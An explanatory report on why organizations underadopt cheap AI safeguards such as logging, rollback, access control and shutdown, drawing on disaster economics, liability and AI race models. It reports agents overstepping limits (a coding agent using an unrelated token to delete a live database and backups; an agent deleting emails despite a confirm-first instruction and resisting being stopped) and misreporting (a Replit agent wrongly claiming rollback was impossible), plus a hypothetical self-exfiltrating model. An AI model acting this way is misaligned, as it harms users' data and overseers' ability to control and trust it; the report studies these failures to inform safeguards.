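# Why organizations underadopt cheap general-purpose safeguards for AI systems

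## Four low-cost safeguards and how to tell when they are neglected

General-purpose safeguards limit harm from many kinds of failure, including kinds nobody has foreseen. Advice on running AI systems often recommends four of them. Logging records the requests a system receives, its answers and its actions, so that people or programs can review them. Rollback returns a model, or the data and software it has changed, to an earlier working state. Access control limits which systems, data and credentials a person or program can use. A shutdown mechanism is a tested way to stop a model or a group of running jobs quickly.

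All four safeguards come from ordinary computing. They matter more now that companies give work to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages or paying invoices. Both developers, who train AI models, and deployers, who use the models in their own work or products, can install these safeguards, but many have them only in some places. Economists and psychologists see a similar puzzle in other fields, where households and firms often pass up cheap protection against rare disasters. Underadoption is the failure to adopt a safeguard whose expected benefit exceeds its full cost, so no one can call a gap in a company's defenses underadoption without comparing the two.

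### What the safeguards do

The argument for protection that works without a diagnosis comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020), a post written with Google, describes actions that help in many kinds of outage and that staff can take before they fully understand what went wrong. Users suffer until the damage stops, so if the only tool is a specific repair, they suffer through the whole investigation. With a general tool, staff can stop the damage first and investigate afterwards. Mace prefers this order because finding causes is very hard to speed up, since teams that could easily find their problems would mostly not have caused them. Some diagnosis is still necessary, because moving traffic off a failing server achieves little if the same faulty release reaches the next server half an hour later.

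In their 2026 guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describe a company where several agents share the job of approving payments and a wrong payment goes through. If each agent keeps its own fragment of the log, nobody can tell which of them made the error. A full log helps with unforeseen failures because the people who set it up do not have to guess which questions investigators will ask. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists incoming messages, tool calls, permission checks, use of credentials, changes to memory and network requests among the events worth recording. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds hand-offs between agents, and a separate identity for each running copy so that investigators can tell identical agents apart.

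Logging prevents nothing by itself, and it loses most of its benefit if an agent can edit its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access to everything.

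A simple form of rollback for agents, described in *Parallax* (2026), saves a copy of a file, configuration or database before the agent overwrites or deletes it. Staff can then restore the copy, whether the damage came from a bug, an attack or a badly worded request. This method can't undo effects outside the company's own systems. For example, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a team can restore its code while a message the agent sent stays public. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reverting a fact the agent has stored, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any of the three, and fewer still offer the last. This suggests that the hardest part of rollback has had the least attention, although the count covers research designs and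 is weak evidence of what companies run.

A calendar agent mentioned by the same government agencies shows the need for access control. It can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. If it were restricted to that person's calendar, any failure, whether a bug or a hijacking, would affect only that calendar. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes a more damaging case in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent was working in a test area when a credential failed to match. While looking for a fix, it found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Techzine reported that the deletion required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. A token that worked only in the test area could not have deleted the live database, whatever led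 the agent to use it.

Shutdown is the simplest of the four safeguards and the easiest to get wrong. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email after she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. People can use a stop command without knowing why an agent is misbehaving, but the command has to work from wherever they are. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* advises teams to identify their "big red button" before they attempt anything risky. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a bad change could spread, but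 teams can't count on stopping a system that way.

### What they cost after the purchase

A safeguard can cost very little money. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (who writes as alexeyondata), describes an accident in February 2026. Grigorev put a new website into the same cloud setup as an existing course platform, against the AI agent's advice, to save $5 to $10 a month. During a cleanup, the agent used an old configuration file and ran a command that destroyed the platform, including two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the cloud bill, and Amazon's support staff then found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

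Several of the repairs were also cheap. Grigorev switched on deletion protection, stored backups separately, and set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup, runs a test query on it, and then stops the copy so that he pays only to store it. The change to his working habits takes more effort. He now reads every plan and runs every command by hand, which loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

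Often the software costs little but running it costs more. Agent logs grow large because each step can include a long chain of reasoning and a lot of context. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that much of this material is repetitive, so staff spend time searching for the useful parts. Logs can also contain sensitive personal data, so the company must decide who may read them and protect them from theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the science, warned that overly broad tracking of model use could put legitimate research and ordinary users under surveillance. Lawyers also worry that a company that keeps detailed records may have to produce them in a lawsuit.

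Human approval slows work down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the full report that it is often impractical where decisions come too fast for a person to check, and people who do check tend to trust the system more than they should. Automatic stops sometimes interrupt harmless work. Suppose a monitor wrongly halts one harmless task in a thousand. A company running 10,000 tasks a day would get about ten needless interruptions, and its staff would soon want to turn the monitor off.

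Another safeguard is practice. Mace thought that a good emergency tool takes a lot of work to build and must fit the particular service, and that backups are practically useless if nobody has practiced restoring them. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage at the company that lasted longer because engineers had never tried the rollback procedures in a test environment, and the procedures turned out to have flaws.

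So the label "low-cost" holds in some settings and fails in others.

| Safeguard | Usually cheap | Often expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | One agent doing routine work with little personal data | Many agents with long records, or medical and legal data |
| Rollback | Files, code and databases the company controls | Payments, sent messages, model weights already released for download |
| Access control | A new agent with a narrow, stable task | An agent whose job cuts across many systems |
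| Shutdown | Jobs that can stop and restart later | Services that customers depend on minute by minute |

### The expected-loss test

The usual test for buying protection uses expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a loss of size L has probability p in a given year, and a safeguard prevents a share r of it, the safeguard saves p × L × r per year on average. It is worth buying if its total savings over its lifetime exceed C, the cost of installation.

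A hypothetical firm faces a 0.5% chance each year of an AI accident that would cost $200 million. A safeguard that costs $1.5 million to install would last ten years and prevent half the loss.

- Yearly benefit: 0.005 × $200 million × 0.5 = $0.5 million
- Benefit over ten years: $5 million
- Time to recover the cost: three years

On these numbers, the firm should buy the safeguard. It would still pay for itself if the yearly probability of an accident were only 0.15%, or if the safeguard prevented only 15% of the loss. But the chance of at least one accident in ten years is only 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, so roughly nineteen in twenty such firms would spend the $1.5 million and see no benefit.

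Running costs can determine whether a safeguard is worth installing. If storage, drills, false alarms and slower work cost $350,000 a year, the net benefit falls to $150,000 a year, and ten years of that only just repays the installation. At a company with expensive engineers, $350,000 doesn't buy much staff time. Calling a safeguard cheap on the basis of C alone ignores running costs, which are the part of the calculation most likely to matter.

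The answer also depends on whose losses L includes. If L includes only the firm's own losses, a firm that fails the test is making a mistake by its own standards. If L includes everyone's losses, the firm may be acting in its own interest and still leaving society worse off. Suppose customers and strangers would bear three quarters of the $200 million. The firm's own L is then $50 million, and the safeguard saves it $1.25 million over ten years, less than its $1.5 million price. The firm gains by skipping the safeguard, but society forgoes $5 million of protection to save $1.5 million. People call both situations "underadoption", but the difference matters because better information might correct a firm's mistake but gives it no reason to pay for other people's safety.

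### Why a missing safeguard is weak evidence

The example included values for p and r, but nobody has good values of either for AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk, and that tests before release cannot reveal every way a system will fail. They also noted that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power.

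Better reporting would help only slowly, because rare events yield little data. If the true yearly probability p is 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that twenty firms like the one in the example would all go ten years without an accident. At 0.15%, the level at which the safeguard barely breaks even, the chance is 74%. Two hundred firm-years without an accident would therefore leave an analyst unsure whether to buy the safeguard, and AI systems change so much within ten years that the early data might no longer apply. Logging is also a source of data on how often AI incidents happen, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, so firms that skip it make p harder to estimate.

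The share of loss prevented, r, is no easier to estimate. PocketOS had backups, so an outsider would have assumed it could roll back, but the deletion also removed the backups and, according to Techzine, the newest surviving restore point was months old. The company's cloud provider recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported, extended its practice of delaying deletions by 48 hours. An estimate of r can also be too low. After an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database in July 2025, the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. The safeguards also depend on one another. Staff cannot reverse an agent's actions without a record of them, and a monitor that detects trouble is of little use without the authority to stop anything.

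A firm without a given safeguard may therefore have neglected it, or may have judged, defensibly, that p was low or that the safeguard would not work. Outsiders can be confident that it was neglect mainly when the price is so low that any plausible p and r would justify paying it. Grigorev's case is close to that. Even at $10 a month, separating the two projects would have cost $120 a year, and it would have paid for itself by averting a single $12,000 loss in a century. This calculation somewhat overstates the case for separation, since people rarely write about shared setups that never failed, but the margin is wide. The invented firm's $1.5 million decision depends on whether p is 0.1% or 0.5%, and no one can currently tell which it is.

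## Theories of why a decision-maker passes up protection worth its price

A firm that turns down the $1.5 million safeguard forgoes $5 million of expected benefit. If the firm would bear the whole $200 million loss, refusing makes it poorer on average. Economists and psychologists have several theories of why a buyer would refuse. Many come from Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School and his co-authors, who developed them mainly for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes.

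Ordinary impatience is not enough to explain a refusal. Kunreuther and Heal (2012), in *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, set out the expected-loss test with future benefits discounted at a steady yearly rate d. The buyer should pay if

C < Σ pB / (1 + d)^t

where B is the loss the safeguard averts in a disaster and the sum runs over every year t of its life. For the invented firm, pB is $0.5 million. Even if it discounts the future by 10% a year, ten years of benefit are worth $3.1 million, about twice the price. It would have to discount by more than 31% a year before refusing made sense. The test also assumes that the buyer knows p and can estimate the costs and benefits, so a firm that refuses is probably departing from the test in some other way.

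### Six biases

In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther (2017) trace most failures to prepare adequately for disasters to six biases, which they think affect organizations as well as individuals. Their worked examples are about floods and hurricanes. For a firm deciding on AI logging or rollback, the same biases would produce different patterns of adoption over time.

| Bias | What the buyer does | Adoption over time if this bias dominates |
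|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Looks only a short way ahead | Stays low for safeguards with a large upfront cost, but not for those a firm can rent by the month |
| Amnesia | Forgets past disasters too quickly | Jumps after an accident, then falls as staff skip drills and cut storage |
| Optimism | Underestimates the chance of a loss | Stays low until the firm has an accident of its own |
| Inertia | Keeps the status quo or the default when unsure | Stays wherever the product's original settings put it |
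| Simplification | Attends to only some of the relevant facts | Patchy, because firms guard against the failure they have in mind |
| Herding | Copies what others do | Slow at first, then fast once well-known firms have the safeguard |

In an interview with Wharton Magazine, Meyer called optimism the most fundamental of the six biases. A firm that estimated p at 0.1% instead of 0.5% would expect $1.0 million of benefit from the safeguard and refuse it, even with correct arithmetic. In *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, Kunreuther and Meyer (2020) write that these biases can arise in careful deliberation as well as in snap judgments. A formal cost-benefit analysis therefore does not correct for optimism if its inputs are already optimistic.

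Inertia and herding matter most when a technology is new. Nearly every firm starts without the safeguard, so firms that keep the status quo and firms that copy others both go without it. Copying can be sensible, since other firms sometimes know more. But a firm that sees no competitor with a tested shutdown mechanism may conclude that its competitors all considered one and rejected it, even when none has considered it.

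This list of biases is weak as an explanation because it can fit almost any history of adoption. If adoption rises after an accident and then falls, the explanation is amnesia; the usual example is people who cancel flood insurance after a few years without a claim. If adoption never changes, the explanation is inertia, and if it rises suddenly, the explanation is herding. The biases explain something only when a researcher names one in advance and checks the timing. A survey taken on a single date can't distinguish myopia, optimism and inertia, because each would appear as a firm without the safeguard.

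### Short horizons and thresholds

Kunreuther and Heal describe an extreme form of myopia in which a decision-maker counts only the benefits of the next year or two. For the invented firm, two years of benefit come to $1.0 million, less than the $1.5 million cost, so the firm rejects the purchase. It would accept if its horizon were longer than three years. Even with the two-year horizon, it would accept if a supplier offered the same protection for $150,000 a year, since each payment would bring $0.5 million of benefit. Ten years of payments total the same $1.5 million, so a firm that accepts the rental but refuses the purchase probably either ignores later benefits or lacks the cash to buy.

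Kunreuther and Heal apply the same reasoning to elected officials, who tend to oppose spending that will not bring benefits before the next election. They call this NIMTOF, for "Not in My Term of Office". A manager who expects to change jobs in two years is in much the same position.

Under a threshold rule, a decision-maker treats any risk below some probability as zero. If the firm's threshold is 1% a year, it counts no benefit from protecting against its 0.5% risk, so it refuses the safeguard at any price, whether the possible loss is $200 million or $20 billion.

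If a firm ignores risks with a probability below 1%, its decision depends on how it describes the risk. A chance of 0.5% a year falls below that threshold, but over ten years it becomes about 5%. The firm can also divide the risk up. Suppose it faces five separate kinds of AI failure, each with a probability of 0.3% a year. Each falls below the threshold, though the chance of at least one is about 1.5%. This matters a great deal for general-purpose safeguards, whose main attraction is that they help against all five. A company that gives each kind of failure its own line in a risk register, and judges separately whether each is likely enough to worry about, could dismiss every reason to buy rollback without considering the total.

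### When finding out costs too much

Buyers may also ignore a rare risk without making a mistake. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) assumes that people weigh expected gains and losses properly but have to spend time or money to learn the true probability of a rare event. *Ignoring Disaster*, their 2001 draft on the same question, gives an insurance buyer three options: ignore the insurance, pay a search cost to learn the probability and the prices, or buy at once without learning either.

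Suppose the invented firm doesn't know p. It thinks p has a 90% chance of being 0.05%, in which case the safeguard would save $0.5 million over ten years, and a 10% chance of being 0.5%, in which case it would save $5 million. Ignoring any extra dislike of risk, the options compare as follows.

- Ignore the risk: $0
- Buy at once: 0.9 × $0.5 million + 0.1 × $5 million − $1.5 million = −$0.55 million
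- Search, then buy only if p is 0.5%: 0.1 × ($5 million − $1.5 million) − S = $0.35 million − S

If a proper study costs $400,000, the firm's best choice is to ignore the matter. If p is actually 0.5%, the firm has passed up a net gain of $3.5 million, but it still chose well given what it knew.

From outside, this firm looks just like one with a threshold rule, but the two would react differently to a change in the stakes or to free information. If the possible loss doubled to $400 million, the firm that was saving on search costs would now gain about $0.45 million on average by paying for the study. The firm with the threshold would do nothing, because it ignores the size of any loss it regards as impossible. If both were told that p was 0.5%, the first firm would buy the safeguard, while the second would still round the figure down to zero.

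A choice that is reasonable for each buyer can be wasteful for the group. If a hundred firms were in this position and faced the same p, each would decline to pay for the study, yet one published study would be worth $35 million to them on average. For AI accidents the search cost may be higher still, since even two hundred firm-years without an accident would leave p uncertain. Kunreuther and Pauly point out that a buyer who trusts the insurance market can infer something about the probability from the premium. AI firms can't do the same with the price of log storage, because it reflects the cost of disks rather than the probability of an accident.

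Limited attention can leave people unprepared for rare events even when information is free. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018), in *Lack of preparation for rare events*, model people who must plan for several situations with limited attention. These people do best to divide their attention so that the probability of each situation, multiplied by the expected loss from acting badly in it, is equal across situations. They therefore accept a thousand times larger expected loss from bad decisions in an emergency that is a thousand times less likely than a normal day. A December 2014 draft of the paper, *Inattention to Rare Events*, uses the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example. Staff had to vent a reactor after the power failed, but the emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity. Those instructions would have cost almost nothing to write, but someone had to think of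 including them.

After a surprise, the same kind of reasoning can lead to a lot of unfocused activity. Sundaresan's *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (2022) finds that when preparation takes effort, people rationally ignore sufficiently unlikely events. When one happens, they become unsure what else to expect. They then put in more effort overall but end up worse prepared on average, because they spread it over so many possibilities. Sundaresan applies this to financial markets. A company that reacted this way to an AI accident would start many projects and finish few, whereas a company that forgets its accidents would install the obvious safeguard and later let it decay.

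Limited attention explains the absence of general-purpose safeguards less well than it explains the absence of emergency manuals. A firm has to imagine a reactor without power before it can write instructions for that event, but it can restrict an AI agent's credentials without imagining every way the agent might go wrong. If attention were the main obstacle, firms should prefer general-purpose safeguards to specialized ones. Firms often lack general-purpose safeguards anyway, which suggests either that there is another obstacle or that these safeguards take more thought than they seem to.

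### Meaning to install it next year

Some firms know the risk, agree that the safeguard is worth its price, and intend to buy it, but still don't. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) explains this with present-biased preferences, in which people give extra weight to what happens now over what happens later. In February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 arrives, most are inclined to put it off.

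Suppose the invented firm counts all future amounts at half their value. Suppose also it will retire the AI system in ten years, so each year of delay loses $0.5 million of benefit.

- Install now: −1.5 + 0.5 × 5 = $1.0 million
- Plan to install next year: 0.5 × (4.5 − 1.5) = $1.5 million

Both figures are positive, so the firm sincerely wants the safeguard. It prefers to install it next year because it counts future costs at half their value. When next year comes, installing is worth $0.75 million and waiting another year is worth $1.25 million. Each year, waiting is worth $0.5 million more than installing. After six years, so little of the system's life remains that even the plan to install next year is worth nothing, and the firm drops the idea. By then it has gone without $3 million of expected protection.

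The firm would delay even if it discounted future amounts by much less than half. If it decides once a year, it delays whenever it counts future amounts at less than 75% of their value. If it can reconsider every month, a month's delay costs only about $42,000, and the firm delays at any weight under about 97%. This is why O'Donoghue and Rabin found that a very small bias can severely harm people they call naive, who believe each time that they will act at the next opportunity. Sophisticated people foresee their own delays. A sophisticated firm that expected to delay for four years would value waiting at 0.5 × ($3 million − $1.5 million) = $0.75 million. It would value installing now at $1.0 million, so it would install now.

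Kunreuther and Heal see procrastination in the preparations for Hurricane Katrina. Emergency planners and the mayor's office in New Orleans knew the risk and understood that the city needed to invest, but they were unsure which investments to make and when. They put off the choice, hoping it would become clearer.

There is a serious objection to applying the calculation to a company's money. O'Donoghue and Rabin's later article, *Present Bias* (2015), stresses that present bias concerns when people enjoy or suffer things and doesn't apply directly to when money changes hands. A company that can borrow has no reason to value next year's dollars at half, so the example describes a finance department badly. It better describes the engineers and managers for whom installing a safeguard means some tedious weeks now. If so, procrastination should affect laborious tasks, such as practicing a restore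 or reviewing an agent's permissions, more than it affects purchases. The rollback procedures that Google's engineers had written but never tried would fit this pattern, though a single case could have many explanations.

### Whether organizations correct these errors

All of these theories began with a single decision-maker, such as a homeowner, but a company has resources that a homeowner lacks. It can research a safeguard once and use the answer for every product. It can employ people to study unlikely events, and its board can ask how much the company could lose in a very bad year, which raises losses that a threshold rule would ignore. Kunreuther and Useem (2018), in *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, drew on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than a hundred large American companies and report that many firms strengthened their risk management after disasters such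 as the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and that boards have become more directly involved in it.

Career incentives may also discourage managers from buying protection, because a disaster may not happen until after they leave. With p at 0.5%, the chance of an accident during a three-year stay is about 1.5%, while the $1.5 million is certain to appear in this year's budget. The Overcoming Bias blog post *To increase efforts to deal with catastrophic risks, shift responsibility from individuals* argues that firms may handle catastrophic risk better than individuals do, because people lose their jobs over big losses and keep them after small ones. That would give a manager a personal reason to overprotect against disaster, but only if it would happen while the manager is still there.

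Kunreuther and Useem's own findings also give reasons for doubt. They found the familiar shortcuts inside these companies, including myopia, risk thresholds, overconfidence and attachment to the status quo. Many of the improvements came only after a catastrophe, when amnesia and optimism are weakest anyway. Budgets can also cause errors. Kunreuther and Heal mention a tenant who would pay no more for a door lock under a five-year lease than under a one-year lease, because the tenant had only $20 to spend on a lock in the short run. A department with a fixed yearly safety budget is in the same position, even when the company has plenty of cash.

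Committees may be more impatient than their members. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, prove that adding up the preferences of people who discount the future at different steady rates always produces present bias. In a committee of two, for example, one member might value each year at 90% of the year before and the other at 50%. On average they value next year at 70% of this year, a drop of 30%, and the year after at 53% of this year, which is only 24% less than next year. The committee is therefore present-biased even though neither member is. In their experiment, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. *Collective dynamic choice (2015)* contains a broader proof that every efficient way of combining such preferences is inconsistent over time unless one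 person dictates the outcome.

In a field experiment with 425 community health workers in Pakistan, IGC (2024) reported that groups showed more present bias than individuals when deciding how to spread work over three weeks. But the researchers formed the groups at random, and a standing risk committee with a written mandate might do better.

The insurance industry is the most awkward case for the optimists, because it employs more experts on rare losses than almost any other. Kunreuther and Heal recount that after the first attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, American insurers went on covering terrorism in most commercial policies without charging for it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers and their reinsurers paid more than $35 billion in claims. Insurers price many other perils well, and this case is famous because it went wrong. But they do best with risks that have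 long records, such as house fires, and they had few such records for terrorism. An AI company's risk staff are in a similar position, with few past accidents to learn from and systems that change every few months.

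## Theories in which skipping protection pays the firm

The insurers who gave away terrorism coverage lost their own money, so their decision looks like a mistake. But a firm that skips a safeguard often risks mainly other people's money, and it can do so without miscalculating. Kunreuther and Heal blame biases for much poor preparation, but they also argue that going unprotected may be economically rational when one party's risk depends on others and the government does not intervene.

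### When others bear the loss

If the hypothetical firm bears a share s of an accident's cost, the safeguard is worth s × $5 million to it. At a price of $1.5 million, the firm does better without the safeguard whenever s is below 30%.

The value of s depends on the kind of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties. Customers who can see that a product is unsafe pay less for it or stop buying it, so the firm bears part of their loss even if nobody sues. Third parties can't respond this way because they aren't buying from the firm. In one of Trout's examples, a model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits crimes there. The developer's share of that loss would depend mostly on whether the law made it pay.

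Customers do not always press sellers much either. Trout notes that businesses struggle to judge a complex AI system's risks before buying it. Sellers can also reduce s by contract. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell AI legal help often limit their liability in their terms of service, and customers who use these services because they can't afford a lawyer can rarely afford to sue.

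Competitors bear some of the loss too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners realized that they were "hostages of each other", because one company's accident damaged the reputation of them all. Trout expects that a similar accident in AI would hurt the whole industry. A careless developer would bear only part of that damage, and its more careful competitors could bear some of the rest.

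### Losses larger than the firm

Liability law can raise s by making firms pay for the harm they cause, but no court can collect more than a firm has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as if it created only $30,000. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and care rises with wealth. The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because injurers who took proper care owe nothing.

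Suppose the hypothetical firm would owe the whole $200 million to other people. Whether it buys the safeguard then depends on its assets and on what "preventing half the loss" means.

| Effect of the safeguard | Liability rule | Firm buys if its assets exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of an accident | Strict | $60 million |
| Halves the damage from an accident | Strict | $130 million |
| Either | Negligence, if courts count the safeguard as proper care | $30 million |

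The second row is higher because a firm with $100 million or less goes bankrupt whether the damage is $200 million or $100 million. Halving the damage helps the victims but saves the firm nothing. A poor firm therefore has less reason to pay for rollback and shutdown, which mostly limit damage after something has gone wrong, than for safeguards that prevent accidents.

Trout reports that studies of environmental hazards found strong evidence of this effect. For AI, Trout asked which developers could pay a sudden $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and many startups probably could not, though Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. These judgments go out of date quickly because the startups' fortunes are volatile. The theory therefore fits small developers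 and deployers better than the largest developers, unless the loss is far above $20 billion.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks other pressures matter more even for startups. Shavell's model counts only the assets a firm has today, but a bankrupt company also loses its future profits. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

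### When a neighbor's risk spoils the purchase

A firm can refuse protection even when it would bear all of its own losses. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) analyze firms that can harm one another. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags. Screening does not protect the airline from a bag that another airline failed to check. For example, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and was transferred to the plane in London.

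Two identical firms can each buy protection at cost c. Protection removes a firm's own risk, which is a probability p of losing L. An unprotected firm also passes the loss to the other with probability q, even if the other is protected. A firm can suffer the loss only once. Its expected cost is as follows.

| | Other firm protected | Other firm unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | c | c + qL |
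| Firm does not | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

If the other firm is protected, buying is cheaper when c < pL. If the other firm is unprotected, buying is cheaper when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

c < p(1 − q)L

The factor (1 − q) appears because the firm's money is wasted if the loss spreads from the other firm anyway. When c is below p(1 − q)L, buying is a dominant strategy, best whatever the other firm does. When c is above pL, neither firm buys. Between these values, both firms buying and neither buying are both Nash equilibria, in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

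In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185, so the cost falls between the lower limit of 180 and the upper limit of 200. Each firm pays 185 if both buy and expects to lose 280 if neither does. A firm that buys alone has an expected cost of 285, 5 more than if it had done nothing. Two sensible firms can therefore each keep an expected loss of 280 when both could pay 185 instead, though either would buy if it were confident that the other would.

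If protection cost 240, each firm would refuse to buy it even if it were sure the other would, because 240 is more than the 200 it could save. Yet both would be better off if both bought protection, at 240 each, than if neither did, at 280 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms need a fine, a subsidy or an enforceable agreement to escape it.

The number of firms also matters, but how much depends on how harm spreads. With ten airlines the lower limit hardly changes, because a bag can blow up only one plane. On a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others, so with ten machines and the same p, q and L, the limit falls to about 77, and it approaches zero as the network grows. AI agents that share credentials and exchange messages are more like the network than the airlines.

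The game assumes that protection does nothing about harm from outside, so it fits some AI safeguards much better than others. The assumption often holds for access control. A company can narrow its own agents' permissions and still lose its data to a supplier's hijacked agent. Rollback, however, restores files no matter who damaged them. In the example, perfect rollback would save a firm 280 if its neighbor were careless but only 200 if its neighbor were safe, so rollback is worth more when the neighbor is careless. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same reversal for vaccination, which is worth more to people whose neighbors are unvaccinated. Interdependence might therefore explain why firms leave permissions loose, but it is a poor explanation for why they lack backups.

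Risks taken by one part of a company can also reduce the benefit of precautions taken by another. A single trader in Singapore destroyed Barings, a British bank, so its careful branches gained little from their precautions. Similarly, a product team benefits less from restricting its agents if another team's agent could ruin the company.

### Delay as part of the price

When firms are racing, the cost of a safeguard includes the profit lost by falling behind rivals. Suppose installing the hypothetical firm's safeguard delays a product by a week, and each day behind a rival costs $500,000 in profit. The delay then costs $3.5 million, which cancels the firm's whole net gain from the safeguard, even if the firm would bear the full cost of an accident. If the rival installed the same safeguard and lost the same week, neither would fall behind.

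*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety testing as something that slows developers down in the race to build artificial general intelligence. It argues that a shared catastrophe would hurt a developer whichever firm caused it, so the prospect of one doesn't affect the choice between going first and letting a rival go first. In the paper's account, only the fear of losing then drives that choice, and every developer skimps on testing.

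Whether a firm in a race gains by skipping a cheap safeguard depends on how much the safeguard slows it down and how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead in capability divided by "enmity", which runs from 0 (teams don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With enmity at 0.5, a team leading by 0.2 takes 40% of full precautions, and a team leading by 0.5 or more takes all of them. Safety in this model reduces speed one for one, but a precaution that barely slowed a team could change the winner only if the teams were nearly level.

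A control that slows work by 0.5% delays a developer by about two days a year, and one that slows it by 5% causes a delay of about eighteen. An eighteen-day delay might matter if rivals released similar models within weeks of each other, but a two-day delay seldom would. Logging and separate backups probably slow work by around 0.5%, while human approval of each action, or access rules that keep researchers waiting, could easily slow it by 5%. Ten small controls can also add up to eighteen days, which gives a hurried manager a reason to resist the tenth. A shutdown mechanism causes most of its delay when someone uses it, so a developer might install one readily and then hesitate to interrupt an important training run.

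Racing also affects which safety work companies do. Trout argues that competition encourages them to fix frequent errors, such as invented facts, because customers notice the improvement. Protection against a rare catastrophe attracts few customers, and a startup that is losing money may think it is more likely to fail by falling behind than because of a catastrophe.

Rivals do not always race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that risk a disaster if their capabilities outrun safety progress. The disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is to race. When it is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead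 before its rival responds. The firms in this model choose how fast to develop AI, so logs or backups would matter to them only through their effect on speed.

Laboratory evidence suggests that more than calculation drives racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved players 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose it about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, although the higher risk gave them more reason for caution. In analyses not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. A firm would gain far less than 50% in speed by switching off its logs, so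 the result applies mainly to precautions that slow development substantially.

### Observations that separate error from incentive

A firm may lack a safeguard because it has misjudged the risk or because it has left other people to bear it. The absence of the safeguard doesn't show which explanation is right, but the two predict gaps in different places and imply different remedies.

| Observation | If firms make errors | If firms follow their incentives |
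|---|---|---|
| Location of the gaps | Even where the firm itself would pay | Mainly where others would pay |
| Reminders and safer defaults | Adoption rises | Little change, or firms switch the safeguard off |
| Greater liability | Little change if the firm treats the risk as zero | Adoption rises among firms that could pay |
| A mandate that later lapses | Many firms keep the safeguard | Firms stop paying its running costs |

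An enforced mandate raises adoption under either explanation, so the rise doesn't show which is right. A rise after a public accident is also ambiguous, because the accident may have reminded managers of the risk or made courts and customers stricter. Copying is easier to interpret, because interdependence predicts that firms will follow others whose systems connect to theirs, while herding predicts that they will also follow unconnected firms.

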